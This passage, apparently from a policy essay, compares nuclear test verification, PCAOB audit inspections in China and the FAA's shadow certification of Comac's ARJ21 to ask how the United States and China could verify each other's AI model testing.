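Confidence grew over time. In February 1990 the American government's annual report on Soviet compliance dropped the word "likely", though it still said that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific leader of a Soviet weapons laboratory, remembered meeting the Americans "with some caution", according to a history by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023). But two years after the experiment he invited some of them to his closed city. Mikhailov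 told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee for targeting American cities, and that being able to put faces to the targets made a big difference.

These recollections come from people who got on well, and relations between the two governments were improving anyway. Leavitt (2004), in *Interview with Troy Wade*, records that the Soviet visitors caused tension among workers at the Nevada test site. Even so, the two sides used the treaty's procedures on three later American tests, and from 1993 their weapons laboratories ran joint physics experiments.

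### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

An auditor's report is similar to a summary result because investors can't examine a company's books themselves and rely on an accounting firm that has done so. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms, to see whether they did the work properly.

China would not allow it. Chinese law required companies to keep their business records in China, and laws on state secrets limited foreigners' access to audit papers, as The Accountant explains. In 2009 China's securities regulator tightened these limits, citing national security. The two countries signed a memorandum in 2013, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*, Chinese companies on American exchanges still didn't comply with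 American auditing requirements.

Congress changed Beijing's incentives with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020. The act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If so, companies that use those firms must make special disclosures and can eventually lose their American listings. In 2021 the PCAOB found that authorities in both mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing full inspections. Up to 200 Chinese companies were at risk of delisting, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*.

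Beijing signed an agreement on 26 August 2022, 20 months after the act became law. Under the agreement, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors would see complete, unredacted working papers and could question the people who had done the audits. They could also pass what they learned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American market regulator. Chinese officials described the agreement somewhat differently in public. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, was careful to say in the board's announcement that it gave complete access "on paper".

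She then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to find out. They inspected audits of eight companies by the mainland affiliate of KPMG and the Hong Kong affiliate of PwC, two of the largest international accounting networks. In December the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access, and it withdrew its 2021 findings. It credited the threat of delisting. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* quotes it as saying that the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created".

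China had given up redaction, its strongest protection for secrets, but kept some control over the procedure. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong and arranged interviews through the Chinese regulator. An auditor who expected a foreign inspection could also leave sensitive matters out of the file, and an inspector would struggle to notice the omission.

The inspections made the access more credible, but they also found deficiencies in the audits that cast doubt on some of the auditors. The PCAOB published its first reports on mainland and Hong Kong firms in May 2023. That November it imposed $7.9 million in fines on three Chinese firms and four individuals, according to its *All International Updates*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* reports that in July 2025 the PCAOB barred a Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies.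 Without access, American regulators would have found such failures much harder to prove.

Suspicion has nonetheless returned. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into whether China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). He wanted to know whether "competent auditors operating by our rules" had robust access. The PCAOB had found in 2022 that it had complete access, but that finding could not show whether China would continue to provide it.

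### A jet without an American certificate

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, an aviation regulator has to certify that the design is safe. Other countries' regulators then decide how much of that work to accept and how much to repeat.

In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a "shadow certification" of the ARJ21, a regional jet built by the Chinese state company Comac. FlightGlobal reported at the time that the FAA was assessing whether its Chinese counterpart, the Civil Aviation Administration of China, had the technical ability to certify the jet, rather than certifying it itself. If the Chinese regulator passed, Comac could apply for an American certificate, which it would need to sell the jet widely abroad. The equivalent for AI would be to let American evaluators observe while a Chinese laboratory tested a Chinese model.

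China certified the ARJ21 on 30 December 2014, six years after its first flight. By then the two regulators had fallen out over technical and bureaucratic issues. Comac stopped talking directly to the FAA, left the remaining disagreements to the two agencies and concentrated on delivering the jet to its first customer, Chengdu Airlines. After more than four years of observation, the jet still had no American certificate, so it could fly only in China and in some Asian, African and South American countries that accepted Chinese approval.

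The FAA's leverage was weak because Comac could do without foreign buyers. It had nearly 350 orders, mostly from Chinese airlines and leasing companies, and few people had expected large sales abroad. Losing American recognition hurt Comac's reputation, but it didn't threaten the program the way delisting threatened Chinese companies in New York.

Industry representatives told GAO, the American government's audit office, that foreign regulators had begun asking for more data before accepting American aircraft, partly because they had less trust in certification by the American regulator, the FAA. Even a regulator with a long record can lose other countries' trust, so an AI agreement would need continuing checks on the more experienced country's evaluators too.

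### Leverage over AI testing

Neither country has an obvious equivalent of the delisting threat. Washington could bar Chinese models from the American market unless American inspectors could review how Chinese evaluators had tested them. That might worry a company that sells access to a closed model. It would have little effect on the developer of an open-weight model, and a developer with enough customers at home could do without American sales, as Comac did. Beijing has even less leverage, because the leading American companies already restrict access from China.

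A market threat would also produce inspection in one direction only. The audit agreement gave American inspectors access to Chinese firms because Chinese companies wanted American investors. The nuclear experiment is politically a better model for reciprocal testing, because each side measured one explosion on the other's territory with its own equipment and both had a larger agreement to gain. For the United States and China, the larger agreement would probably be about trade, since their AI talks in September 2026 took place alongside trade consultations. A dispute over tariffs could then end the exchange of test results.

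Private groups may be able to start without any leverage. In July 1986, while official talks were stalled, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began installing seismic stations around the Soviet test site. According to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a 1988 conference paper, no American scientists had previously been allowed into the Soviet Union to verify arms control. The Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size so the Americans could calibrate their instruments. American and Chinese research groups could similarly test an old open-weight model together before their governments reach any agreement.

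### What an explosion has that a model test lacks

Other countries can detect an underground nuclear test without the host government's cooperation, because the explosion shakes the ground. In July 1985, a seismic station in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of only a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometers away. Testing an AI model produces no such signal. If a Chinese evaluator tested a model and said nothing, or reported a test that never took place, Washington would have no independent evidence to check against until it could use the model itself. Technical proof that a test took place could fill part of this gap, but only with the host's cooperation.

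The explosion also had a true yield that did not depend on how well anyone measured it, so Soviet scientists could not make a 200-kiloton bomb release 150 kilotons by handling the cables carelessly. A model's score, however, falls when its testers make little effort, and a foreign observer who reads the same screen will see the same low score.

One observed test would be much less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons. An on-site measurement at Semipalatinsk improved American estimates of later Soviet tests because the rock under the site stayed the same, whereas testers' effort can change from one AI model to the next.

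Company audits are the closer comparison because an audit, like a test of an AI model, is skilled work that outsiders can't see, and a careless firm can do it badly while still following the required steps. American inspectors chose which files to review after the work was finished, so a firm couldn't reserve its best staff for the audits that would be inspected. Inspectors of AI testing could ask for the same right. Governments would be less willing to hand over unredacted files, which would include the secret test items. Each might agree to open only the files of tests whose items it had already retired.

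Retired tests might be a year old or more. That delay would be acceptable for catching a pattern of poor work but too long for a warning about a new model. Observation that lasted as long as the ARJ21's shadow certification would be even slower.

American analysts overestimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests in Kazakhstan because they used a formula based on tests in Nevada, and their government spent years calling the results a likely violation. American evaluators could make the same mistake when they retest a Chinese model with their own tasks and harness, so they should compare results on a reference model before they attribute a gap in scores to cheating.
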